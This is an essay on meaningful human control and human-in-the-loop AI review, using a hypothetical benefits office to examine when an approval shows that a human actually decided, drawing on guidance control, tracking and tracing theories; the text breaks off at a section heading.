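# Meaningful human control and the evidence that a human decided in human-in-the-loop AI systems

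## What human-in-the-loop, meaningful human control and an audit log are

In a human-in-the-loop system, the AI's output has no effect until a person acts on it, usually by approving it. For example, hospital software may suggest how urgently a patient needs care and leave a nurse to confirm, or a judge may receive a computed risk score but must still pass the sentence. The reviewer is the person whose approval or rejection the system requires. Software normally records each approval, and an organisation can produce those records when somebody asks whether a human made the decision. However, the records may not show whether the reviewer judged the recommendation or was rubber-stamping, which means approving recommendations without a judgment that could have led to rejection.

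In a hypothetical case, a benefits officer receives 1,000 AI recommendations a month, 500 to grant a claim and 500 to refuse one. No claimant gets an answer until she approves or rejects the recommendation. Rejecting it reverses the outcome, so rejecting a refusal grants the claim. The system is wrong in 20 cases: ten of the grants should be refusals and ten of the refusals should be grants. An officer who approves everything unread gets 980 decisions right, pays ten people who do not qualify and turns away ten who do. A faultless officer would approve 980 recommendations and reject 20. A final decision that departs from the recommendation is called an override, so the two officers differ by only 20 overrides in 1,000 decisions.

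### Gates and switches

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the word "loop" to early engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the moving parts, and a human can join the circuit. A benefits decision has no such feedback circuit. In everyday use, keeping a colleague "in the loop" means informing someone who will not normally need to act. Wilson and colleagues think the metaphor mostly obscures what people do in decision systems. Their term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, describes using the label "human-in-the-loop" to reassure people when the human has no evident effect.

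*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines a person's role by what their action causes rather than by where they are relative to the loop. A person is in the loop of a decision process if no run of the process can produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions when nobody outside it intervenes, but the person can prevent, modify or override a result.

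Suppose the benefits office changed its software so that every recommendation took effect at midnight unless the officer objected. Her approval would no longer be required, and she could only veto. If she fell ill for a month, 1,000 people would get decisions she hadn't reviewed, including the 20 wrong ones, whereas under the old rule they would have waited for her. An influential scale of automation puts approval at level 5 and a limited time to veto at level 6. Baum and Laux argue that moving from one to the other changes the kind of role the person has, although on the scale it is only a small increase in machine authority.

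Some writers use the terms more loosely and would say a manager is "in the loop" merely because she could in theory override a hiring algorithm. Under the definitions used here, she is "on the loop" if hiring goes ahead without her. A person's role can also differ between processes in the same system. A car may need the driver's confirmation to change lanes but choose its own route around traffic, which puts the driver in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing.

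Being a gate proves little about whether a person decided. In each of the 1,000 cases, the claimant would have received no decision if the officer had not clicked, because the software requires her click. That would be true whether she studied every file or clicked while talking on the phone. Baum and Laux accept this consequence and count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine". Whether the officer decided depends on whether she would have rejected the recommendation had there been good reason to, which the definition of a gate does not address.

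A person on the loop monitors the system and can intervene. If they change a result, that result depended on them. If they watch and leave it alone, they make no causal difference to it, though their watching still has value if they would have stopped a defective result. The result would have been the same if they had not been watching, so it is not evidence that they were.

Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for a person who is prepared and placed to monitor a system consciously and intervene, so as to reduce its risks substantially. By this definition, a reviewer who clicks "approve" without genuine judgment is in the loop but is not overseeing the system. They also define oversight as an on-the-loop role, though the same person may also serve as a gate whose approval is required. This second claim is a proposal about terminology, and the point about the reviewer holds even if one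 rejects it.

### Meaningful human control

People who debate autonomous weapons ran into the same difficulty more than a decade ago. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes these weapons as selecting and engaging targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. In March 2013, a British minister assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and stated that this could be entirely legal.

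*Killer Robots* (2013), a commentary by the British weapons-policy non-profit Article 36, compared the assurance with the doctrine note and asked the government to define what it had promised. Article 36 wanted "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and listed minimum requirements. The operator must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for proposing a particular target and the weapon's likely effects. A human must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

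In a background paper for a UN meeting, Article 36 (2016) based the demand for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in a substantive sense. In Baum and Laux's terms, that person is a gate, so Article 36 was already arguing that a gate is not enough for meaningful human control.

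The word "meaningful" is deliberately open. Article 36 preferred it but granted that "appropriate" or "effective" would raise the same question, and that states would have to work out what the necessary control consists of. That openness may have helped the phrase spread. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, points out that the phrase also lost its ending, "over individual attacks". Without those words, it could refer to control over a weapon system, over some of its functions or over each attack. Benefits offices can shift between the same meanings. A manager who chose the software and can turn it off has control over the system, but there may still be nobody who controls the outcome of any one claim.

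In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued that policy-makers and designers had the principle of meaningful human control but no detailed theory of it. They proposed one, first for weapons and then for civilian systems such as self-driving cars. They use the term for control that leaves humans morally responsible for what an automated system does. Being in the loop is not enough, because a person may have too little information, or too few options, to influence what matters morally. Even a person who makes a substantial and intentional causal contribution may lack meaningful control if they cannot respond appropriately under the circumstances or do not appreciate what the system can do. The theory has two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and facts, and tracing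 requires that some human understands the system and can properly bear responsibility for it.

Diplomats have moved more slowly than philosophers. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), but they gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

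### The responsibility gap

Control matters to these authors because of a worry about responsibility that is older than the phrase "meaningful human control". Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the principle that we may hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With most machines, the operator is responsible for what the machine does when it works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. This division fails when a machine keeps learning in use. Matthias imagines an elevator that has adapted to a building's traffic and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented this, so blaming the manufacturer would be unjust. A responsibility gap exists where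 nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility for them.

Human-in-the-loop seems the obvious fix, since a person who can take responsibility reviews each output. Matthias dismissed this as the "trivial solution" in a footnote about software that diagnoses lung cancer. The software was meant for places without a senior pathologist, and if every machine could have an expert checking it, nobody would need the machine. This argument seems too hasty for a benefits office, where an officer with recommendations may well get through more claims than one without them. But she saves time only by doing less on each claim than she would if she decided it from scratch, so the more complete her review, the less useful the system is to her employer.

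Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to war. The paper's example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not control or predict the choice, and may have told the buyers that such things could happen. The commander's orders influenced the machine but did not determine what it did. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons is unethical, because a just war requires that somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it.

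Sparrow thought that requiring human approval of every strike would solve this problem only in the short to medium term, because the pace of combat would eventually leave no time for it. He also thought a version of the problem remains "even when human beings have the last word". A fighter pilot who fires at an icon that software has marked as an enemy relies on a judgment the pilot did not make, and if the marking is wrong, it is unclear whether the pilot should answer for the result. The benefits officer who sees "refuse: income too high" on her screen is in much the same position.

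*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems do not necessarily create such a gap, and that a gap would not necessarily be a problem. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that the person who sets an AI agent to work should answer for what it does regardless of fault, because that person had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. If they are right, someone can be answerable for an outcome even when no reviewer decided anything, so it is important to distinguish answerability from human authorship of a decision, meaning that a particular person's own judgment settled the outcome.

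### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is ambiguous. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose the officer approves one of the ten wrong refusals without reading it. She is causally responsible for it, because her click is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together suffice for the refusal. So is whoever chose to buy the software. Causal responsibility is easy to acquire, and many people can have it at once.

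Role responsibility comes with her job, which includes checking recommendations. Porter and colleagues add that a role should require only what its holder can practically achieve, and 1,000 claims a month is roughly 50 each working day. Legal liability depends on the rules that apply to her and her employer. Moral responsibility requires not only that she caused the outcome, but also that she could in practice have chosen otherwise and that she knew the consequences or could reasonably have foreseen them. The click establishes causation, but the other two conditions need other evidence.

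Porter and colleagues count omissions among the things people can be responsible for, so the officer who rubber-stamps a refusal may still deserve blame for failing to read the file, even if the refusal reflects no judgment of hers.

A reviewer can also be blamed for too much. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who absorbs the blame for a system's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures. Software can push a reviewer towards this position even while it makes the work safer. *Don't blame me* (2026) warns that decision support which restricts an overseer's choices also weakens the causal connection between the overseer's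 actions and the harm.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies Elish's term to a reviewer who handles 300 proposals a day, or about a minute and a half each over an eight-hour day. It treats that reviewer's approvals as evidence that the design of the oversight failed. This would go too far as a general rule, because the benefits officer would approve 980 recommendations even if she checked every one perfectly. It is easier to accept the book's narrower claim that an approval does not transfer responsibility from the organisation to the person who clicked.

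### The audit log

Computer security has a narrower notion of accountability than any of these. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as a property that makes it possible to trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. This helps investigators isolate faults and detect intrusions, and makes it hard for people to deny later what they did. Technical accountability is, similarly, the ability to reconstruct from records which component or person did what, and when.

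NIST's glossary defines an *audit log* as a chronological record of system activities, such as who had access and which operations they performed. It defines an *audit trail* as a record detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events that led to an operation.

In the benefits office, each of the month's 1,000 log entries records the AI's recommendation, when the officer opened the case, when she clicked, her decision and her user ID. An investigator might learn from one entry that she opened a claim at 10:02:10, with a recommendation to refuse, and approved the refusal 41 seconds later. If nobody else uses her password, the technical accountability is excellent. But the log doesn't record the correct answer, so it doesn't identify the 20 errors. It also doesn't record what she read or thought.

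More detailed tracking would not necessarily close that gap. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026), a paper on academics who use AI in peer review, grants that a trace of contributions can show where a judgment originated. Whether the reviewer has made it her own depends on whether she has assessed it, agrees with it and could defend it from her own understanding. The log entry would be the same whether an officer spent those 41 seconds reading the claimant's income records or finishing a phone call.

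## What must be true for a human to have decided

If the officer spent those 41 seconds reading the income records, saw that the claimant earned too much and approved the recommended refusal for that reason, she decided the claim. If she was finishing a phone call, it seems odd to say she decided anything about the claimant. If the records had shown that the claimant qualified, she would have rejected the recommendation in the first case but still approved it in the second.

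Philosophers have tried for decades to explain this kind of difference, mostly to work out when people are morally responsible for what they do. Their theories of responsibility contain most of what an account of deciding needs, although being responsible for an outcome is not quite the same as having decided it.

### Guidance control

Much of the work on meaningful human control borrows from a theory that two American philosophers published in 1998. As a first approximation, Fischer and Ravizza (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of that book, suggest that people have "guidance control" of an action when it issues from their own, weakly reasons-responsive mechanism. A mechanism is whatever process leads to the action, such as weighing up a file, following a habit or giving in to a craving. The finished theory asks for a mechanism that is moderately responsive, which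 means two things:

- It is regularly receptive to reasons. Across a range of situations, it would lead the person to recognise good reasons for acting differently, in a pattern that makes sense, and some of those reasons must be moral ones.
- It is at least weakly reactive to reasons. In at least some situations where there is a good reason to act differently, it would lead the person to do so for that reason.

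The theory therefore requires a person to recognize reasons more reliably than she acts on them. Suppose the benefits officer must fill in a two-page form whenever she rejects a recommendation. She notices nine of the month's ten wrong refusals but approves eight of them to avoid the form. She rejects the other because that claimant is about to be evicted. Her mechanism still meets the theory's condition. This seems right, because she knew that eight people were losing money they were entitled to and let it happen, so those refusals are her decisions and she deserves blame for them. But she is not much of a safeguard, because nine of the ten errors survive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's condition is stricter. It requires that a person be able to act on strong reasons "in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances", and she might not meet it.

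Some people fail both versions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an agoraphobe who sees that someone in the street needs help and accepts that he ought to go out, but can't. Powerful drugs, brain lesions, addictions and coercive threats can excuse people in the same way, because the process behind the action either bypasses their reasons or barely responds to them.

The mechanism must also be the agent's own. For this, she must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may praise or blame her for them, and she must believe both things because of her evidence. Fischer, in *The Free Will Revolution*, adds that someone who acquires these beliefs can, given certain further conditions, truly say "I did it my way". The requirement excludes people whose behaviour responds to reasons only because somebody has brainwashed or manipulated them. It would also exclude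 a new benefits officer whose manager has wrongly told her that the claims on her screen are old ones, given to her for practice. Even if she reads every file carefully, she doesn't know that her decisions affect anyone, so she has not taken responsibility for refusing people money.

Ownership without responsiveness is possible too. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin knows that the method is random, and can't blame the coin for the result. An officer who resolves on Monday to approve whatever appears on her screen that week is in a similar position. The policy is hers and she must answer for it, but it does not respond to anything in the files. (It would be a different matter if she had good grounds for trusting the software, as the next section discusses.)

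### Could she have decided otherwise?

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued against the idea that a person decides only if she could have decided otherwise, using a kind of example now named after him. Suppose a man called Black wants the officer to refuse a particular claim, and has secretly implanted a chip in her brain. If she were about to conclude that the claimant qualifies, the chip would make her conclude the opposite. But she reads the file, sees that the income is above the limit and refuses the claim for that reason, so the chip never intervenes.

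She could not have decided otherwise, yet she seems just as responsible for the refusal as she would have been without the chip, which played no part in it. In *Responsibility and Self Expression*, Fischer describes such a person as in control of her behaviour without having control over it. Some philosophers reply that she still had an alternative, since she could have begun the train of thought that would have set off the chip. That freedom seems too slight to explain why she is responsible.

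If the verdict is right, guidance control must depend on the process that actually produced the refusal, which was her reading and weighing of the file, and not on what she had the power to do. She had guidance control if that same process, without interference from the chip, would have led her to grant the claim given a different file. This comparison establishes only that the actual mechanism has, in a phrase that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote, "some actually operative dispositional feature". It doesn't imply that she could have brought the other situation about. Similarly, a glass in a well-padded box is still fragile even though the padding prevents it from breaking.

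This matters for evidence because organisations often defend their procedures by pointing to the powers an officer had. They may say that the "reject" button worked, that she had the authority to use it and that nobody pressured her. All of this could be true of an officer who approves 1,000 recommendations without reading them. She could have rejected any of them, but the way she handled them would have led to approval whatever the file contained.

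It is hard, though, to say which mechanism she used. The officer on the phone would stop clicking if the fire alarm rang, and she would start reading if her manager announced spot checks. If the mechanism is described as "getting through the queue", it responds to plenty of reasons. She may well have guidance control of her clicking, and deserve blame for it, but none of those reasons concern the claimant.

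For a human to have decided a claim, she must have responded to the reasons that bear on its outcome. The process an officer actually used to review the recommendation must have been likely to reveal any good reason to reject it and lead her to do so. She must also have understood that she was settling a real claim, and her judgment must have taken effect. These conditions allow for mistakes, so an officer who reads a file properly but overlooks an error has still decided the claim, though wrongly.

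### Tracking

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply guidance control to whole systems, including the software, its interfaces, its users and the rules around it. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a person's mind can extend into the tools they use. If so, an automated system can be part of the mechanism through which people act. The theory also suits such systems because it is compatibilist, meaning that it allows people to be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes. It does not make responsibility depend on a special human power that would be lost once a machine took over part of the work.

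Their first condition, tracking, adapts an idea that Robert Nozick used to define knowledge. Suppose a tennis fan is watching Federer come close to beating Nadal in a Wimbledon final. She makes a coffee, comes back to see Federer serving at match point, and switches off, confident that he is the champion. But rain had stopped play while she was in the kitchen, and the broadcaster was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. When play resumes, he wins again. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she doesn't know that he won this year, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

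Nozick therefore requires a belief to vary with the facts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into a pair of conditionals about a targeting method and whether it would register children at the target. For the benefits office, the pair would be:

1. If the claimant did not qualify, and the office used its procedure, the procedure would not grant the claim.
2. If the claimant did qualify, and the office used its procedure, the procedure would grant the claim.

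Logicians write these as ¬Q □→ ¬G and Q □→ G, where Q is "the claimant qualifies" and G is "the procedure grants the claim". The box-arrow marks a subjunctive conditional, which is about what would happen. An ordinary "if–then" in logic is weaker, because it is true whenever its "if" part is false. "If this claimant does not qualify, the procedure refuses her" is therefore true of every claimant who does qualify. The subjunctive version could still be false of such a claimant, because the procedure might have paid her even if she had earned too much.

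The same pair can test whether the officer decided. The first test is whether she would reject the recommendation if it were wrong, and the second is whether she would approve it if it were right. The officer who approves everything passes the second test in all 1,000 cases and the first in none. In the 490 cases where the software correctly recommends a refusal, she is like the tennis fan, because the result is right but she would have approved the recommendation even if it had been wrong.

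A system must track human reasons as well as facts. If the legislature raised the income limit, the office's decisions would have to change accordingly. A procedure that read every payslip correctly but kept applying the old limit would fail this requirement.

Good results don't guarantee tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies and made no errors on new pictures. It relied on snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves and none of the huskies, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Benefits software could go wrong in a similar way if it learned to refuse people from certain postcodes because most past applicants there earned too much. Its monthly accuracy might look excellent until someone poor moved to one of those postcodes and applied. To track the right property, the software would have to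 give the right answer across a wide variety of possible cases, including unusual ones.

Tracking can also depend on who is using the system. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a fuel gauge that always shows 10% more than the tank holds. It tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the bias, but not for a new crew that doesn't. Likewise, if the benefits software overstated every income by 10%, an experienced officer might correct for it and her replacement might not. The office would then lose tracking when she retired, even though the code had not changed.

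None of this requires perfection. A system that works with probabilities can still meet the tracking condition, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose. The theory doesn't determine whether 980 correct recommendations in 1,000 is enough. It does allow the threshold to vary with the stakes, so a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop.

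### "Demonstrably and verifiably"

According to the full condition, a system under meaningful human control must "demonstrably and verifiably" respond to the relevant human moral reasons. A system that does respond to them still fails this condition if nobody can show that it does. Meaningful human control therefore depends partly on evidence, unlike authorship. An officer who read the file and judged the claim for herself decided it, even if she cannot prove that she did.

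An organisation that claims meaningful human control must therefore prove what the officer would have done in cases that mostly did not occur, such as one where the same claimant had a lower income or the same refusal contained an error. A log can't show this, because it records only what the officer did with the file she had.

Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes the worry about whether the appropriate person is responsible when a system causes harm from the worry about whether we know who that person is. People often confuse the two, but someone may be responsible even if nobody can identify them, for instance because too many people worked on the system. The same distinction applies to deciding, since a person may have made a judgment even if an investigator finds no evidence of it.

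### Tracing

The second condition takes its name from cases like that of a drunk driver. At the moment of the crash he may be incapable of responding to anything, but his responsibility traces back to his choice to drink when he knew he would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this from one person to everyone who designs, programs, operates or deploys a system. At least one of those people must meet both parts of the condition:

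- They understand, or are in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have.
- They understand, or are in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of those effects and the role they occupy.

The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. In one of the paper's military examples, the programmers know how limited a weapon is but assume that the commanders will answer for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they have had too little training with it. This leaves a responsibility gap even though everyone means well. The same gap could easily arise in a benefits office. The supplier's engineers might know that the software misreads irregular earnings and assume that the officer catches the errors, while the officer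 knows that she answers for her decisions but has never heard of the problem.

Tracing can also lead back to an earlier failure by the operator. Van den Hoven argued in 1998 that pilots should check, or have others check, whether a cockpit will allow them to do what they ought to do. If a pilot could have made that check but didn't, and the system later prevents him from avoiding a collision, his responsibility traces back to the omission. Designers have a matching duty not to make such checks unduly difficult. By this reasoning, an officer who has 41 seconds for each claim may not be responsible for missing an error in that time, but she or her manager may be responsible for having agreed to the quota.

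### Control without a decision, and a decision without control

The theory allows a system to be under meaningful human control without always tracking the operator's reasons, provided it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people, such as designers, legislators or policy-makers. Suppose the benefits rules are clear and the software applies them almost perfectly, making one error in 1,000 instead of 20. Its engineers have tested it on unusual cases, can show how it responds to them, and accept that they are accountable for its mistakes. The officer approves every claim without reading it. This office plausibly meets both of the theory's conditions, but the officer decides none of the claims.

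When a rule is simple, legislators have arguably partly decided the cases it covers. A parliament that denies benefits to anyone with an income above a certain amount has settled what should happen to each such person, but no legislator judged that a particular claimant's income was above the limit. Many rules are less simple. If the law asks whether someone has made "reasonable efforts" to find work, a person or a machine has to judge what is reasonable for that claimant, because the legislators have not.

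The same split appears in the debate about weapons. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Others think that a commander who follows proper targeting procedures before deploying a weapon can keep control without being involved in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven side partly with the latter. They agree that a person can control an outcome from a distance in space and time, but doubt that current military practice gives commanders enough understanding of such weapons to meet the tracing condition. Whatever the answer for weapons, the two camps are asking for different things. A near-time decision gives each attack an author, while a good procedure gives the commander control over a class of attacks. (Setting rules in advance for AI agents raises this issue again, in a later section.)

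The opposite case is a careful officer in a bad system. Suppose the office's income records are six months out of date and nobody has noticed. The officer opens each file, compares the income with the limit, looks for anything unusual and rejects recommendations that the records don't support. She would have decided differently if the records had supported a different decision. The decisions are hers, just as a ruling is still the judge's when it relies on a forgery that nobody could have detected. But the office would refuse a claimant who lost her job last month, so it fails tracking. The officer's diligence can't fix this, because she never learns about the job loss.

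A person can also have authorship of her decisions in a system that lacks human control overall. If one officer in twenty reads her files and the other nineteen approve everything, she decides her claims, but the office still lets through most of the software's mistakes.

Whether a system is under control and whether a human decided a particular case are separate questions that need separate evidence. An organisation can't show that an officer decided a claim by showing that its software is accurate and well governed. And even if an officer really did consider a claimant's file, the system may not have been under control.

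### Near and distant reasons

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human ones, so somebody has to settle whose reasons a system should follow. *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) tries to sort these reasons by studying cars that can drive themselves part of the time. Many reasons can explain a single movement. For example, a car turns right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, go home, and have an early night so that she can do well at work. The paper places such reasons on a scale of proximity. Near ("proximal") reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simple and close in time to what the system does. Distant ("distal") reasons, such as plans, are more complex and affect behaviour through nearer ones. A society's norms and values are more distant than a person's own plans, and may reach the system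 through traffic law.

They apply the scale to a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. In terms of near reasons, the car was under control, because it would have braked if the driver had pressed the pedal and it drove itself because he had let it. But he also had the more distant aim of arriving safely, and the car could not respond to that once he stopped paying attention. It did not detect that he was unable to step in, so it could not switch to another strategy, such as slowing down and stopping in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control, if it makes the system respond better to the reasons that matter.

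They sketch two rules for such a car. It should rule out any near reason that conflicts with a more distant one, then act on the nearest reason that remains. In one of their stories, Lucy insists on driving herself home through fog, and the car lets her until it has to swerve around a wreck she hasn't seen. Her near intention was to drive straight on, but her more distant plan was to get home safely. John comes along later, notices the accident and would rather not stop. When he grabs the wheel and accelerates, the car disables the steering and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help.

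Mecacci and Santoni de Sio don't necessarily recommend John's car, and they note that other rules could give more weight to individual freedom. But the example shows that a system can be under human control even when its user didn't decide the outcome. The car tracks society's reasons, expressed in a legal duty to rescue, and John's decision to drive on has no effect. Similarly, if a benefits officer approved a refusal although an attached payslip showed an income below the limit, the software could block her click and grant the claim. The office would track the legislators' reasons better than before, and claimants would probably be glad, but it would be wrong to record the result as the officer's decision.

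An obvious objection in 2019 was that no machine could understand reasons well enough to spot such conflicts. The paper answered that people within a system can do some of this recognition and that good design can build in the rest. The objection is weaker now that AI models can read a payslip and compare it with a rule. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) is one example of the continuing engineering work. Which reasons should take priority remains a political and moral question.

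### Motives or facts?

Veluwenkamp thinks that this literature has been vague about what a reason is. Intentions, plans and goals, which make up the proximity scale, are strictly speaking not reasons. A *motivating* reason is the reason for which somebody acts, and on a common view it consists of a belief and a desire. A *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. For example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. If it isn't going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one. Both near and distant reasons can be motivating without being normative, since people can be wrong about turning the wheel as well as about choosing a career.

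According to Veluwenkamp, tracking must concern normative reasons, because the theory of guidance control does. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons, because they want the high and believe that the drug will provide it. But they lack the ability to respond to the good reasons they have to stop. If responding to one's own motives were enough for control, addicts would be in full control.

The argument seems right about individuals, and it has consequences for the benefits office. If an officer wants to keep her rejection rate low, software that hides the files most likely to contain errors serves her motives well, but it does not respond to the fact that a claimant qualifies. If tracking meant serving the motives of whoever uses the system, this office would meet the tracking condition.

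Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to have meant something closer to motives, at least in part. They discuss a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, because she wants the advantage that an unlawful attack will bring. They hold that tracking is satisfied, since the weapon responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are wrong. They can therefore say that she was in control and is to blame, which is surely right. A purely normative reading makes that conclusion harder to reach, because the weapon does not respond to the strong reasons against the attack.

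A similar disagreement underlies a more recent objection. Wood (2026) imagines setting an office thermostat to 72°F when a colleague with a medical condition, who could fall ill in a cold room, is coming to a meeting. The thermostat senses how warm its owner feels and lowers the temperature because the owner is wearing a thick sweater. It thus fails to track a moral reason the owner had. Wood maintains that the thermostat was under meaningful human control throughout and that its forgetful owner neglected an obligation. If tracking concerns motives, the case is not a counterexample, because the thermostat did what its owner wanted. If tracking concerns normative reasons, the thermostat fails the condition, and one must either accept that its owner lacked meaningful control or give up tracking as a requirement.

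Wood uses the example to defend weapons that nobody can guide or override after launch. People can control them beforehand by limiting where and how they operate and by linking each deployment to a particular human decision. Wood calls systems that carry out their users' wishes within such limits "will-extending", in contrast to "will-offloading" ones. The distinction also helps identify who made a decision. The thermostat's owner decided on 72°F, even though she was not thinking about it when the room cooled. An officer who approves benefit recommendations without reading them has made no comparable decision, because the software is not carrying out any view of hers about who should get benefits.

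### Can tracking identify who decided?

Followers of the theory have sometimes treated tracking as a way to find the person in control, by identifying the people whose reasons the system follows and holding them responsible. Veluwenkamp argues that this can't work if all normative reasons are *agent-neutral*, meaning that they apply to everyone in the same circumstances. An *agent-relative* reason refers essentially to the person who has it. For example, anybody has a reason to visit a woman if the visit would make her happy, but I have a further reason if she is *my* mother. Under classical utilitarianism, everyone should maximise happiness, and all moral reasons are agent-neutral. On that view, any moral reason the operator has is also a reason for the designer, so knowing that a system follows those reasons doesn't single out either of them.

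Defenders of the theory can avoid this problem in three ways. They can deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but that would conflict with many moral theories. They can go back to motives, which do belong to particular people, but then they can no longer rely on the theory of guidance control. Or they can stop using tracking to assign responsibility and use only tracing for that, which is the option Veluwenkamp prefers.

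In a benefits office, the fact that a claimant earns less than the limit is a reason for the officer to grant the claim, and equally for her manager, her replacement and the engineer who wrote the software. We therefore can't tell from the office's response to that fact which of them, if any, made the judgment. To show that a particular person decided, we need evidence that the outcome depended on that person's own process of recognising and acting on the right reasons, not just evidence that the system tracks those reasons.

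### Disputes about the concept

Some critics doubt that the phrase "meaningful human control" is clear enough to be useful. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, cites Davidovic and Robbins, among others, as saying that the concept remains rather vague and contested in law. The phrase does not specify who must have control or over what. The human might be the designer, the officer, the government or even the claimant, who has some control if she can see and correct her own records. They might control the data that trained the software, the information it receives in each case or its outputs. Humans can control a system well in one of these respects and badly in another.

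People can also demand control without asking what it is for. If the aim is to reduce wrong refusals, a second automated check might help more than an officer. If the aim is to make somebody answerable, a named manager may be enough. But if claimants are owed the attention of a person who considers their case, neither is enough, however accurate the results. This is some reason to treat human authorship as a separate question, since the tracking and tracing conditions were not written to answer it.

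"Responsible" can also mean different things. Kozlovski describes an executive, Herbert, who has the final say in hiring and turns down an applicant, April, who complains of discrimination. A panel finds Herbert responsible. The panel might mean that he is *accountable*, so that blame or punishment is appropriate, or *answerable*, so that he must explain the choice. Or it might mean that the choice is *attributable* to him because it reflects his own values and commitments, and this sense is the closest to authorship.

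In another version of the story, which Kozlovski takes from a 2022 paper by Baum and others, Herbert rejects April because an accredited system recommended it. The system is biased against Black women, but he can't see its reasoning and justifiably believes it has no such bias. Baum and colleagues argue that he is not accountable because he lacked sufficient access to what he was really doing. But he is still the person who turned her down, and April could reasonably ask him why. He could truthfully answer that the system recommended it, but that would not give her a reason that had anything to do with her.

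To track reasons, a system has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them against each other and act on the result. Kozlovski focuses on cases where the weighing does not favour any single option. Discussions of meaningful human control have paid little attention to this "reasons underdetermination", which creates problems for both tracking and tracing.

Suppose the benefits office has one hardship payment left and two qualified applicants. One is about to lose her home, and the other has a disabled child who needs equipment. There may be no fact about which applicant should get the money. In that case the pair of conditionals does not apply, because it covers what the procedure would do if an applicant did or did not qualify, and both do. An officer who thinks hard about the two families and chooses one has decided, even though a colleague could defend the opposite choice equally well. If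 software picked whichever applicant came first alphabetically, the reasons would support its choice just as well, but nobody would have judged the matter.

To tell these apart, one would have to ask what would have happened if the reasons had changed substantially, for instance if the landlord had withdrawn the eviction notice. Comparing the outcome with a correct answer would not distinguish them. A small change in the reasons might leave the choice as hard as before, so even a careful officer could reasonably stick to her decision. But if she would still have given the money to that applicant without any threat of eviction, it is doubtful that her comparison of the two families determined her choice.

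## When accepting the machine's answer is still a human decision

Suppose three officers in the benefits office each approve 1,000 of the software's recommendations in a month without opening a file. Nadia relies on the software because she has tested it. She took 400 old claims whose correct outcomes were known from later investigations, decided them herself from the original files, and checked her answers and the software's against those outcomes. She had made 20 mistakes and the software eight. Tom relies on the software because his manager told him to. Ruth used to read every file, but she found less and less to correct and at some point stopped reading them.

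All three would have approved a refusal whatever the claimant's file contained. But it seems unfair to group Nadia with Ruth, because Nadia has evidence that the software's decisions on claims are better than hers, and sensible people often defer to better judgment than their own.

### Why deferring can be the right thing to do

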